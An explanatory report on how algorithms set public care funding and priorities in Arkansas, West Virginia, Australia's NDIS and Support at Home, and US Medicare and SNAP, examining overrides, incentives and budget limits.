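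Before the change, the members who sued had received more than the algorithm's figure. Afterward they lost substantial amounts, although their needs had not decreased, because the figure had gone from being an estimate to being close to a limit. Comparing the algorithm's output in 2014 and 2015 would not have revealed this cause.

Officials said they still granted exceptions to keep people safe and healthy, but the judge found little evidence of this in the record. The only reason given in several refusal letters was that the request exceeded the budget. Hearing officers treated that budget as fixed unless a person's needs had changed, and the state won every such appeal in the 2015–16 financial year.

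APS owned the algorithm and kept it secret, and the state official who ran the programme testified that she did not know exactly which factors went into it. According to The Dominion Post, the algorithm had overestimated some clients' budgets since 2011 and set others too low. In September 2016 the judge granted a preliminary injunction to the named plaintiffs, finding that the secret formula probably violated due process because nobody could tell how it reached its results. The judge did not rule that the amounts were unlawful.

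The Dominion Post reports that the state had a budget of $89 million and wanted to take some people off the waiting list. In court, the state argued that returning to the 2014 levels would burden taxpayers and threaten its ability to enrol more people. The judge sympathised, but held that the plaintiffs' health needs outweighed the state's finances. Citing an earlier appeals decision, he wrote that the state could reduce benefits but not "for purely budgetary reasons".

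The state's argument has some force. If the programme spent 10% less on each of its 4,534 members, the same money would pay for about 500 more people at the lower average cost, nearly half the waiting list. The people on the list were not parties to the case, so the judge weighed the plaintiffs' care against the state's finances, not against the care those people were waiting for.

Soon after the injunction, the judge certified a class covering everyone subject to the algorithm since October 2014, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. In 2018, in *T. v. Bowling*, the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia granted part of the state's request to lift or change the injunction.

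### Australia's NDIS

Australia is planning a similar change to its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government intends to assess them with I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that the tool will determine funding for 800,000 people, about 100 times the number in the Arkansas programme. Australia already uses an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, in home care for older people.

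The reform is also meant to save money. The May 2026 budget forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years, and the government's bill largely keeps the cuts it proposed, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law*. That sum covers the whole package, so it does not show how much the government expects to save through I-CAN.

On 17 August 2026 SBS News expected the Senate to pass the Securing the NDIS for Future Generations bill within the week, with the support of the opposition Coalition. The Senate seems to have passed it, since by 22 September the bill had a number on the federal register of legislation in the form used for Acts.

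The government argues that spending is growing too fast for the scheme to last. Ministers describe I-CAN as the gold standard. The minister for the NDIS, Jenny McAllister, has complained of poor service and conflicts of interest among plan managers, the firms that handle participants' funding. McAllister wants to replace the open market with a panel of firms chosen by the government, as Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*.

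Critics say that the cuts will cause harm and that the services the states are supposed to provide instead may not be ready. Weisenberger's narrower criticism of I-CAN itself, published by an outlet hostile to the reforms, relies on an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate. According to these sources, nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the version the government plans to use. It may also count as a medical device under Australian law, and the government has not asked the regulator to approve it.

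Even if validation showed that I-CAN measures support needs very well, the government could still set payments too low, because someone has to decide separately how many dollars each result is worth. The savings forecast makes that decision more important. If the government paid the full cost of whatever needs the assessors found, it could not know the total until they had finished. To guarantee a saving through the tool, it would have to choose the dollar values with the total in mind. It could instead save elsewhere, for instance by narrowing eligibility.

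Plaintiffs in Idaho uncovered the state's failure by obtaining the records behind its formula, and Arkansas could not defend the hours it allocated because it had lost its records. These cases suggest asking for the data and reasoning that connect an I-CAN assessment result to a sum of money. Publishing an annual count of people who receive more than their calculated budget would reveal a change like West Virginia's.

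### The case for such tools

The main defence of these tools is that people with similar needs get similar amounts. When a nurse decides, the result may depend on which nurse visits or how well the applicant argues. Arkansas said its old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of either. Both may be right, since officials would have had no evidence either way if they never compared what two nurses would decide for the same person.

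A second defence is that the agency can plan its spending. In the example of 100 people, the agency knows at the start of the year that it will spend 500,000. West Virginia, which let its contractor approve extra requests one at a time, found out only afterwards that it had overspent. English councils similarly use points formulas to estimate a person's care budget before planning the care.

Brant Fries, a professor of public health at the University of Michigan whose work the Arkansas system is based on, told The Verge that studies support this way of allocating care and that it helps officials do what they can with the money they have. Those studies support sorting people into groups, but they do not establish how many hours each group should get, which Arkansas decided for itself.

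Fries also called the way Arkansas introduced the system "really stupid". He recommends letting people keep their old hours or reducing them gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the results. Arkansas did neither, he says. Both measures cost money, so a state that adopts a tool to save money quickly has a reason to skip them.

Cutting home care can cost a state more than it saves. The Arkansas department estimated that services specific to its home-care programme cost about $8,500 a person each year. The total cost for each person in the programme was $18,170, compared with $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution. If the state cut the programme's own services by 10%, it would save about $850 a person, but the extra cost of institutional care would cancel that saving if more than roughly one person in 38 then moved into an institution.

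The remaining disagreement is about whether the people affected need to understand the formula. Richard Eppink, the ACLU lawyer in the Idaho case, thinks a system is not working as it should if it is too complex to explain to them. Fries replies that his washing machine is not simple either, and that capturing more detail serves the public better. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while a person who receives 5,400 cannot tell from the figure whether it is the cost of her care or her share of what was left.

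An agency could tell her this without explaining the formula. Her letter would say that her assessment came to 6,000 and that the agency will pay 5,400 this year. She could then challenge the first figure as a mistake about her needs and take up the second with the people who set the budget. The agency could still treat cases consistently and control its spending, but it would have to admit in writing that it was paying less than the need it had measured.

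## What happened when an algorithm began to set home-care funding in Australia?

Australia's home-care programme for older people, Support at Home, openly gives some of them less funding than they were assessed as needing. When places are short, it can offer a person 60% of the assessed amount and the rest some weeks later. Before receiving this offer, she has already faced several other limits. She has waited for an assessor, one algorithm has put her in one of eight funding classes, another has given her a priority category, and she has waited again for the government to release a place.

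Support at Home replaced the Home Care Packages scheme on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act came into force. Since then, assessors have had no power to change the funding class that the algorithm produces. The most detailed public account of the results is *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged-care reforms.

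### Waiting for an assessor

People first wait for an assessment, before any algorithm runs. At 31 March 2026, 98,606 referrals for assessment were on hand, down from 103,527 three months earlier. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), reports about 113,150 people waiting in October 2025. Not all of them were waiting to be assessed for Support at Home, because the same system also assesses people for entry-level help and for care homes.

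The median wait for an assessment nearly doubled in four years, from 14 days in 2020–21 to 27 in 2024–25, and was 25 days in January to March 2026. The audit office gives an average of 53.5 days for October 2025, excluding assessments in hospital. The two figures cover different months, but very long waits for a minority of people would also raise the average far above the median, and the Inspector-General writes that waits of three to six months are not uncommon.

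Pressure on assessors can also affect what they record. They now do more assessments by telephone, which is cheaper and quicker but doesn't let them see how someone manages at home. Many assessors told the Inspector-General that older people understate how much help they need. A person with early dementia may wrongly say on the phone that she cooks for herself, and the algorithm will use that answer.

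### From answers to a funding class

The assessor enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that contains 11 clinically validated tests. An algorithm then turns the answers into a class. Internal records that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three steps:

1. The algorithm identifies what the person can do for herself.
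2. It takes account of how well her needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than those of other people with similar abilities and support.

The result is a funding class in Support at Home, a place in the entry-level programme, or a finding that the applicant is not eligible for ongoing help at home.

According to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, the department insists that this is a rule-based process, not artificial intelligence. The government's Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps but omit the regression equations used in the third. In October 2025 an official said in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Anyone with the equations could do so, but the public did not have them, and the department did not publish information about the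 classification algorithm until 6 October 2026.

The main clinical complaint is about the order of the algorithm's steps. The Inspector-General argues that it gives too much weight to physical ability at the start, so it may steer people who move about well towards low funding before it takes their cognition into account. Someone with dementia may be physically able to shower but unsafe doing it alone. She also objects that the algorithm assigns a funding class without working out which services a person needs and what they cost, so the person has to fit their care to the money.

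Her evidence of wrong results comes from media coverage and from what people across the sector have told her office, and she calls the poor outcomes "suspected". She shows how the design could fail people with dementia, but she has no figure for how many people this has happened to.

The data behind the algorithm are also open to question. The department trialled the questionnaire in 2023, when 22 assessment organisations completed 22,002 assessments, 10% more than planned. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2024) records that the shares of First Nations people and of people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds fell below target, as did the share of specialist assessments done in hospital. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data for the department, found that assessors made very little use of the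 cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The trial therefore produced limited data on cognition, which is where critics think the algorithm goes wrong. The department has since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to change the algorithm, and these may have provided the missing data.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes the more general point that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. Whether they compound depends on how the tool combines them. Errors in several tests of the same ability tend to cancel out, but a mistake at an early step carries through to the result if that step rules out the higher classes. The article's stronger point is that no study has compared the tool's assessments with the services people later used and how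 they fared.

### From points to a place in the queue

The funding class fixes how much a person will get, and a separate algorithm decides how soon. It adds up points for her circumstances.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs urgent access to ongoing home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
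| Has waited more than six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

Five points make a person "urgent", four "high", two or three "medium", and one or none "standard". People rated urgent should get care within a month. The department estimates waits of six to seven months for medium and seven to eight for standard.

Under the table, a 78-year-old woman who lives in a secure home in Melbourne and is not Indigenous scores four if she lives alone, has dementia and urgently needs support. However ill she is, she cannot score higher or be classed as "urgent" unless she has motor neurone disease, which since June 2026 has carried five points by itself. If she lived with her husband and had no dementia, her urgent need for support would put her in the medium category.

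Only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue at the end of December 2025 were rated urgent, about one in 1,000. That figure somewhat exaggerates how rare urgent ratings are, because the programme serves urgent cases within a month, so they spend little time in the queue. The places released in the next quarter are a fairer measure, and 1% of them went to urgent cases and 4.4% to high-priority ones.

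The Inspector-General suspects that money is part of the reason, because tighter criteria for "urgent" let the government take longer to release places. She offers no document showing that anyone set the threshold for that purpose. Lowering the threshold would also do little for the queue as a whole. If half the people waiting were classed as urgent and the government released no more places, it would miss the one-month target.

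### Releasing the places

The government, rather than either algorithm, sets the number of places, and its announcements can be hard to interpret. In the first quarter of 2026 it released 79,145 places, but only 21,500 were additional. The other 58,000 or so had belonged to people who no longer used them.

The queue for a place fell by 24% in those three months, to 100,191 people at 31 March. In June 2023, under the old scheme, it had been 28,665. The government plans to have 420,000 places by mid-2027, almost three times as many as in 2020. But the Inspector-General notes that growth is slowing, from around 25% a year five years ago to about 10% in 2026–27.

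Interim offers explain some of the recent improvement. The number of people allocated the 60% rate rose 48%, from 36,403 at the end of December to 53,718 three months later. (The Inspector-General puts the rise at about 32% because it divides by the later figure.) The official queue shrank by 31,175 people, but it may leave out people who have taken an interim offer. If it does, up to 17,315 of those 31,175 left the queue with only part of their funding.

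At 60% each, 53,718 people on interim offers cost as much as about 32,200 people on full funding, so the government can help about 21,500 more people at once for the same money. But a woman whose class is worth $30,000 a year gets only $18,000 a year on an interim offer, and 10% of that goes on care management, which leaves $16,200 for services. People wait ten weeks on average for the remaining 40%, and some wait 17. The programme does not backdate it, so a ten-week wait costs her about $2,300.

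Some help is presumably better than none, as the Inspector-General accepts, but interim allocations don't help people who can't find a provider to accept them. One provider in an industry survey said it was declining them because they strained clients' finances and limited the services clients could have.

She may also be unable to afford the place. Participants pay part of the cost of some services, and those who need more care can pay more. About three-quarters receive a full or part Age Pension. Applications for hardship relief rose by 88% in the first two months, and the Inspector-General has heard of people who withdrew from services because of the cost. The government has since moved to pay in full for help with showering, dressing and continence.

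The median time between applying and starting ongoing services was 347 days, according to a departmental report of April 2026. Most of that wait came before the new system, though people often cite the figure against it. Someone who started services at the end of March 2026 after a 347-day wait had applied in April 2025, more than six months before the algorithm began to set funding. The figure also leaves out anyone who died or gave up before services started.

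In June 2026, HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* described a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait that, the site said, "the algorithm decided was acceptable". The algorithm would have put him in a category, but how long people in that category wait depends on how many places the government releases. A better algorithm could therefore have helped him only by moving him ahead of someone else.

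The Inspector-General thinks releasing places sooner would pay for itself. By her figures, a year in a care home costs taxpayers around $123,000 and a year of support at home around $30,000. Leaving people without support for a year would then save money unless the wait put more than about one in four of them in a care home for that year. The calculation leaves out hospital bills and the low chance of leaving a care home, and including them would strengthen her argument. She also cites a scheme for veterans that coordinates care and delays entry to care homes by almost 13 months. She says its results suggest savings of nearly $2 billion a year if it applied to everyone. But veterans may differ from other older people in ways that affect the result, and she wants the government to commission independent modelling.

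An earlier Senate inquiry, the Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery*, recommended ending the rationing of packages, but only as fast as the sector could deliver them. Extra funding does not get people care in a town with no care workers.

### How assessors lost the override

Officials told a Senate hearing that the government had decided to use the algorithm in the 2024–25 budget process, and that removing the override was a decision "made by government".

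Taylor Fry wrote its review before the classification system's planned first use in July 2024. The consultants understood that further testing would inform how far a human decision-maker kept the final say. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding, and said that judging whether it was good enough to replace a human was outside the scope of their work.

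In May 2025 the official guide still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare. On 14 October departmental officials were settling "dot points on override". They planned to release the new assessment manual on 31 October and phone the assessment organisations about it the same day. The override rule took effect on 1 November, when Support at Home began.

The manual lets an assessor override the tool only to recommend short-term care, such as an end-of-life programme, or residential care. Nobody may move a person between classes of ongoing home support. The override button stayed in the software, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told staff that it would monitor its use and raise unsuitable overrides with the assessment organisations, at first in a "supportive and educational" way.

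Officials presented the limit on overrides as a clarification of the law. They said section 81-10 of the Rules sets the criteria for each class and doesn't allow any class other than the one the tool gives. That reading seems right, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to choose a different one. But the government wrote the Rules, and the restriction was new to assessors, who had been able to adjust results a few months earlier. Even the talking points described overrides as "now limited".

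The officials' account leaves unclear when the government decided to remove assessors' power to override the algorithm. It may have made that decision in the 2024–25 budget, in which case the department was still telling assessors a year later that they could adjust results. Or it may have approved only the use of the algorithm in that budget and removed the override later. The department blacked out much of the October correspondence, including legal advice, so the records do not show which happened.

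### The department's case

The department argues that discretion produced very uneven results. Under the old scheme, 20–25% of packages were at the top level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. About $4 billion also went unspent, which suggests that some people held packages larger than they could use. The department says it should share limited funds consistently, and the algorithm gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same amount.

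A hypothetical example shows how much such variation can cost. Suppose a top-level package costs $60,000 and the others average $25,000. A region with 25% of its packages at the top level spends $3.4 million on 100 people. A region with 60% at the top level spends $4.6 million, enough to pay for 136 people at the first region's mix. When a programme has a queue, generous assessments in one region lengthen the wait elsewhere.

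This is also the best answer to the Inspector-General's argument that aged care is an outlier because clinicians decide who needs support in Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Medicare pays for everyone who qualifies, whereas Support at Home has to find the money for any extra funding a clinician awards. West Virginia's overspending shows how quickly routine exceptions add up when nobody tracks the total.

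The department has weaker evidence that the old decisions were wrong. The jurisdictions with many top-level packages may have had frailer applicants, and people may have left money unspent because they could not find a worker or were saving for an emergency. Assessors also still have discretion under the algorithm. It gives the same class for the same answers, but an assessor chooses the answers, and two assessors may record the same person differently, particularly if one visits and the other telephones. The department itself stresses that completing the questionnaire takes a lot of clinical judgement. Because assessors can no longer change the class, they might be tempted to change an answer instead.

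The department could have controlled the variation without banning overrides. The software prompts assessors to give a reason whenever they use the override, so the department could have looked for organisations that raised classes unusually often and checked their cases.

### Reviews, a bill and the Ombudsman

A person who disagrees with her class has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it, and can later go to a tribunal. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reported in July 2026 that requests for review had risen nearly sixfold. The rise is better evidence of discontent than of error. People may have asked for a review because assessors could no longer fix a result on the spot, and the number of requests doesn't show how many succeeded. Reviewers also seem to have limited power to change a class. They can correct a wrong answer, but if the Rules tie each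 set of answers to one class, they have to confirm the class when the answers are right.

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*), alluding to Robodebt, the unlawful automated debt scheme. In April the Ombudsman announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review.

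On 2 July the Senate passed a private member's bill, with support from several parties, to return decisions about support levels to human assessors. The same day the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, announced a narrower change that would let assessment organisations refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae said he expected this to apply to "a very small number of assessments".

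The bill would let the assessor who has met the person set her level of support, while under the minister's plan the assessor can only request a change, and an official in the department that pays for the care decides. The minister's plan keeps control of total spending with the department, which is a reason for the government to prefer it and for critics to distrust it. The Senate vote alone did not make the bill law, and when the Ombudsman reported in October, assessors still had no power to replace the algorithm's result.

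The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It also found that the department's public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, one about explaining and reviewing automated decisions and the other about a body to audit them. The Ombudsman welcomed the material the department had published that month, but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

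The Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm reaches clinically sound results or estimate how many people were put in the wrong class. The report supports the complaint that assessors cannot fix errors and applicants cannot see them, but it is not evidence that errors are common. The department pointed to its 22,000 trial assessments and the later 200,000. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, so they do not show that the version now in use is reliable.

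The Ombudsman wants a law that lets assessment delegates, the officials who formally approve each class, substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation without committing to it, and referred to its own route for complex cases, which the government expects to open for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Senate committee examining Support at Home has issued only an interim report, in November 2026. An independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms should report in the first half of 2027.

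### What a test of the algorithm alone would have missed

Suppose clinicians reassessed 1,000 applicants and found that the algorithm had put every one in the right class. The woman whose class is worth $30,000 a year would still receive services for only 18 days of her first year if she waited the median 347 days. Those services would be worth about $1,480. On an interim offer they would be worth about $890, or 3% of the annual amount the algorithm had correctly calculated.

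The test would also have given the same result on 31 October 2025 as on 1 November, although the consequences of a mistake changed overnight. Suppose the algorithm gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong. If assessors can override it and they correct half of those errors, 50 people still have the wrong class. The override helps if assessors wrongly change fewer than 50 of the 900 correct results, but if they wrongly change more than 50, the department was right to remove it. The algorithm's error rate is 10% in both cases, so judging the override requires a record of what assessors changed and whether they were right to, which neither side has produced.

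A test of the funding classes also would not have revealed the rule that keeps a housed, non-Indigenous woman in Melbourne out of the urgent category, because a different algorithm applies that rule. The independent review will cover both algorithms. If it covers nothing else, it will leave out the number of places and the 60% offers, which can change what a person receives even when neither algorithm changes.

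## How do staff targets and payment rules change what is done with a recommendation?

Australia's government made a rule that barred home-care assessors from changing a funding class. Most agencies let staff disagree with a tool, and many laws require a person to make the final decision. But managers and legislators can get much the same result as a ban by making disagreement slow, risky or expensive.

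Suppose a caseworker has 1,500 minutes a week for 100 cases. Accepting the tool's recommendation takes 10 minutes, while overriding it takes 60, because she has to gather evidence and write out her reasons. Accepting all 100 recommendations would take 1,000 minutes, and each override adds 50, so she can override at most 10. If the tool is wrong about 20 people, at least 10 mistakes will go uncorrected even if she spots them all. With 120 cases, she could override only six. A manager who saw her accept 114 of 120 recommendations might conclude that she trusted the tool, when she may just not have had time to override more.

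Besides caseload, performance reviews and payment rules can affect what a caseworker does with a recommendation. If her review depends on agreeing with the tool, overriding it can hurt her career. If the agency pays a penalty only for overpayments, she has a reason to underpay. If her employer earns a share of whatever it saves, it gains when she refuses people benefits.

### Rationing time on the front line

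*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of this problem among teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public. These workers have more clients than they can serve properly, so they ration their time. They make people wait, ask fewer questions, sort clients into types and sometimes concentrate on those most likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the policy the public receives, whatever the legislature intended.

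Lipsky's account suggests that staff under pressure will use an algorithm in whatever way saves them time or trouble. They may follow it, ignore it or enter answers that produce the result they want.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* is based on eight months of research at an agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. The agency used CANS, an assessment of foster children's mental-health needs that also sets their foster parents' pay. Researchers observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 members of staff, 14 of whom described a lack of time for proper assessments. Ten said the agency could seldom provide the level of foster care that CANS recommended for a child, because there were too few good homes.

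Two data specialists said that caseworkers' yearly performance ratings depended on submitting assessments on time, because the state needed the scores to release money. This gave caseworkers a stronger incentive to finish assessments quickly than to get them right.

Linking foster parents' pay to the scores made this worse. Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months, so payments can fall when foster parents help a child recover. Caseworkers feared that unhappy foster parents would give up the child, so they raised the scores to keep the payments up. Half of the participants said that new staff learned to do this from colleagues and from experience. Many saw no other way to use their judgement, because state law required the tool and they could not override its result.

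The same agency also used an assessment called 7ei without these problems. Teams discussed a child's and carer's wellbeing in seven areas and planned what to do next. The agency's leaders refused to combine the seven areas into one score because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single number. Seventeen of the 20 participants liked the open discussion 7ei allowed. But 7ei did not set anyone's pay, and that may be why staff didn't manipulate it, rather than its design.

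All of this evidence is testimony from one agency, supported by the researchers' observations. Nobody counted how many scores caseworkers changed, or by how much. Twelve of the 20 staff did say the first CANS assessment was useful, because it recorded a child's needs at the start.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, can choose instead of the government's own coverage. The government pays a plan a set amount for each member, so the plan gains when it spends less on care. One large cost is rehabilitation after a hospital stay, and a tool called nH Predict forecasts how many days of it a patient will need.

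UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, in 2020. The insurer says it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. But the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents, that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to every stay, staff could not approve even one extra day without missing it. If it applied to the average, a team with 100 such patients could approve 20 extra days in total. One patient could stay ten days longer, but once the team had used all 20 days, each further day would have to be offset by another patient leaving earlier than forecast.

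Such a goal would also make it harder to judge the tool's accuracy. If staff end coverage close to the forecast day, stays will match the forecasts and the tool will look accurate. To find out whether patients left too soon, someone would have to check what happened to them afterwards, such as how many returned to hospital.

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* describes their allegation that the AI tool overrode doctors' decisions. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases, so this figure does not measure how often the tool is wrong.

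In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with members and its duty to deal with them fairly (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The plaintiffs then asked for internal records, and the company opposed the request (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026). On 9 March 2026 the court granted the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, and UnitedHealth had until 29 April to comply (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

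The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the order as a sign that courts may force insurers to disclose how such tools work. But the order was about access to documents, and the judge did not decide whether the 1% goal existed or caused anyone to lose care. The public evidence for the goal is therefore still STAT's account of the internal documents.

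### WISeR pays contractors for refusals that stand

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, pays doctors for each service and has rarely asked them to get approval first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one technology company uses AI to help review requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can skip the request, but then the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

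Medicare's ordinary contractors also review some bills, and CMS pays them for the cost of doing so. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they avert, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically pays in that area for the service and anything billed with it. The discount removes savings that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway. The quality multiplier reflects how accurate and prompt the company is.

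If the benchmark for an injection is $1,000, the discount is 3% and the payment rate is 10%, a company with a full quality score earns $97 for refusing the injection and nothing for approving it.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards that CMS added. A clinician must review every refusal. A company earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, and CMS takes the payment back after a successful appeal. CMS pays the company only once for each patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and the company pays for every new review.

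A company therefore profits from a wrong refusal only if the doctor gives up. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 injections, earning $97 on each refusal that stands and spending $30 on each new review. If doctors contest 80 refusals and win, the company earns $1,940 on the other 20 and spends $2,400 on reviews, so it loses $460. If they contest only 40, it comes out $4,620 ahead, so the incentive to refuse wrongly is strongest where doctors are too busy to contest.

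The quality multiplier is supposed to deal with that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10% (EFF, 2026). This penalty is weak, but stronger than it sounds because it applies to everything the company earns. A 10% cut cancels the gain from wrong refusals as long as they make up less than a tenth of the refusals the company is paid for. If the share were higher, the company would still gain unless CMS withheld all its payments or ended its contract, which CMS can do.

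Refusals also affect which doctors stay in the programme. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved can become exempt from review. The company earns nothing from an exempt doctor, so each refusal may bring in money now and preserve the chance of earning more from that doctor later.

### What happened in WISeR's first year

In Texas, the company initially approved about 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, so their review seems to have been more than a formality there. Most of the requests held up at the first stage should have gone through, though some may have passed only because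 the requesting doctor sent missing paperwork.

Refusals were more common elsewhere. EFF's records show that two companies together refused over 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix, the company for Washington State, refused more than it approved. All six companies work under the same payment rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why Virtix refused so many more than the company in Texas. Doctors in the two states may have sent different kinds of requests, or one company may have read the coverage criteria more strictly. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, even though approvals earned it nothing.

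*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusals. New Jersey's company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old, though it was supposed to decide within three days. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The letters do not show whether any patient lost care they needed.

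Evidence on delays comes from hospitals, which have an interest in getting paid. Senator Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes WISeR, and her office published a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval for procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks.

The best evidence of WISeR's effect is a comparison with other states. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap was widest in the first three months and narrowed in the next three. WISeR very probably caused the drop, but the researchers could not tell whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care. The comparison also cannot separate the effect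 of paying companies by savings from the effect of requiring approval at all, which may have led some doctors to stop requesting it.

The total savings may be small. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year, because few patients use these services and most of the spending is on skin substitutes for wounds. The cost of skin substitutes has grown mainly because of rising prices, which requiring approval does not address.

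Opponents in Congress have not stopped the pilot. In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a rule, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a bill to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law keeps WISeR running until 11 December 2026, and the next spending bill could end the pilot.

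### SNAP and the price of a payment error

SNAP helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The states decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, but the federal government has paid the whole cost of the benefits. H.R. 1, the federal budget law of July 2025, will make many states pay a share based on their error rates.

The error rate combines overpayments and underpayments and does not measure fraud. USDA (2026), the US agriculture department, put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, slightly below the 10.93% that USDA (2025) announced. According to Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Announces FY 2025 State Payment Error Rates in SNAP*, a state with a rate of 6% or more will have to cover part of its benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. The share starts at 5% and rises to 10% at an error rate of 8%, and to 15% at 10%.

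The steps make small changes very expensive. The table shows what states that each pay out $1 billion in benefits would owe in the first year.

| Error rate | Payments in error | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | $59 million | nothing |
| 6.0% | $60 million | $50 million |
| 9.9% | $99 million | $100 million |
| 10.0% | $100 million | $150 million |
| 13.4% | $134 million | nothing for a year |

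At the 6% line, another $1 million in mistakes costs the state $50 million. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP, 2026), a think tank that opposes the change, notes that Nebraska's error rate is a tenth of a point below that line. The last row comes from an exception that senators added late, which delays the charge for states with the highest error rates. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that Alaska, whose rate was over 23%, will benefit. APHSA, the association of state human-services agencies, counts ten states that will avoid the charge in the first year, seven jurisdictions with a delay and 36 that may have to pay.

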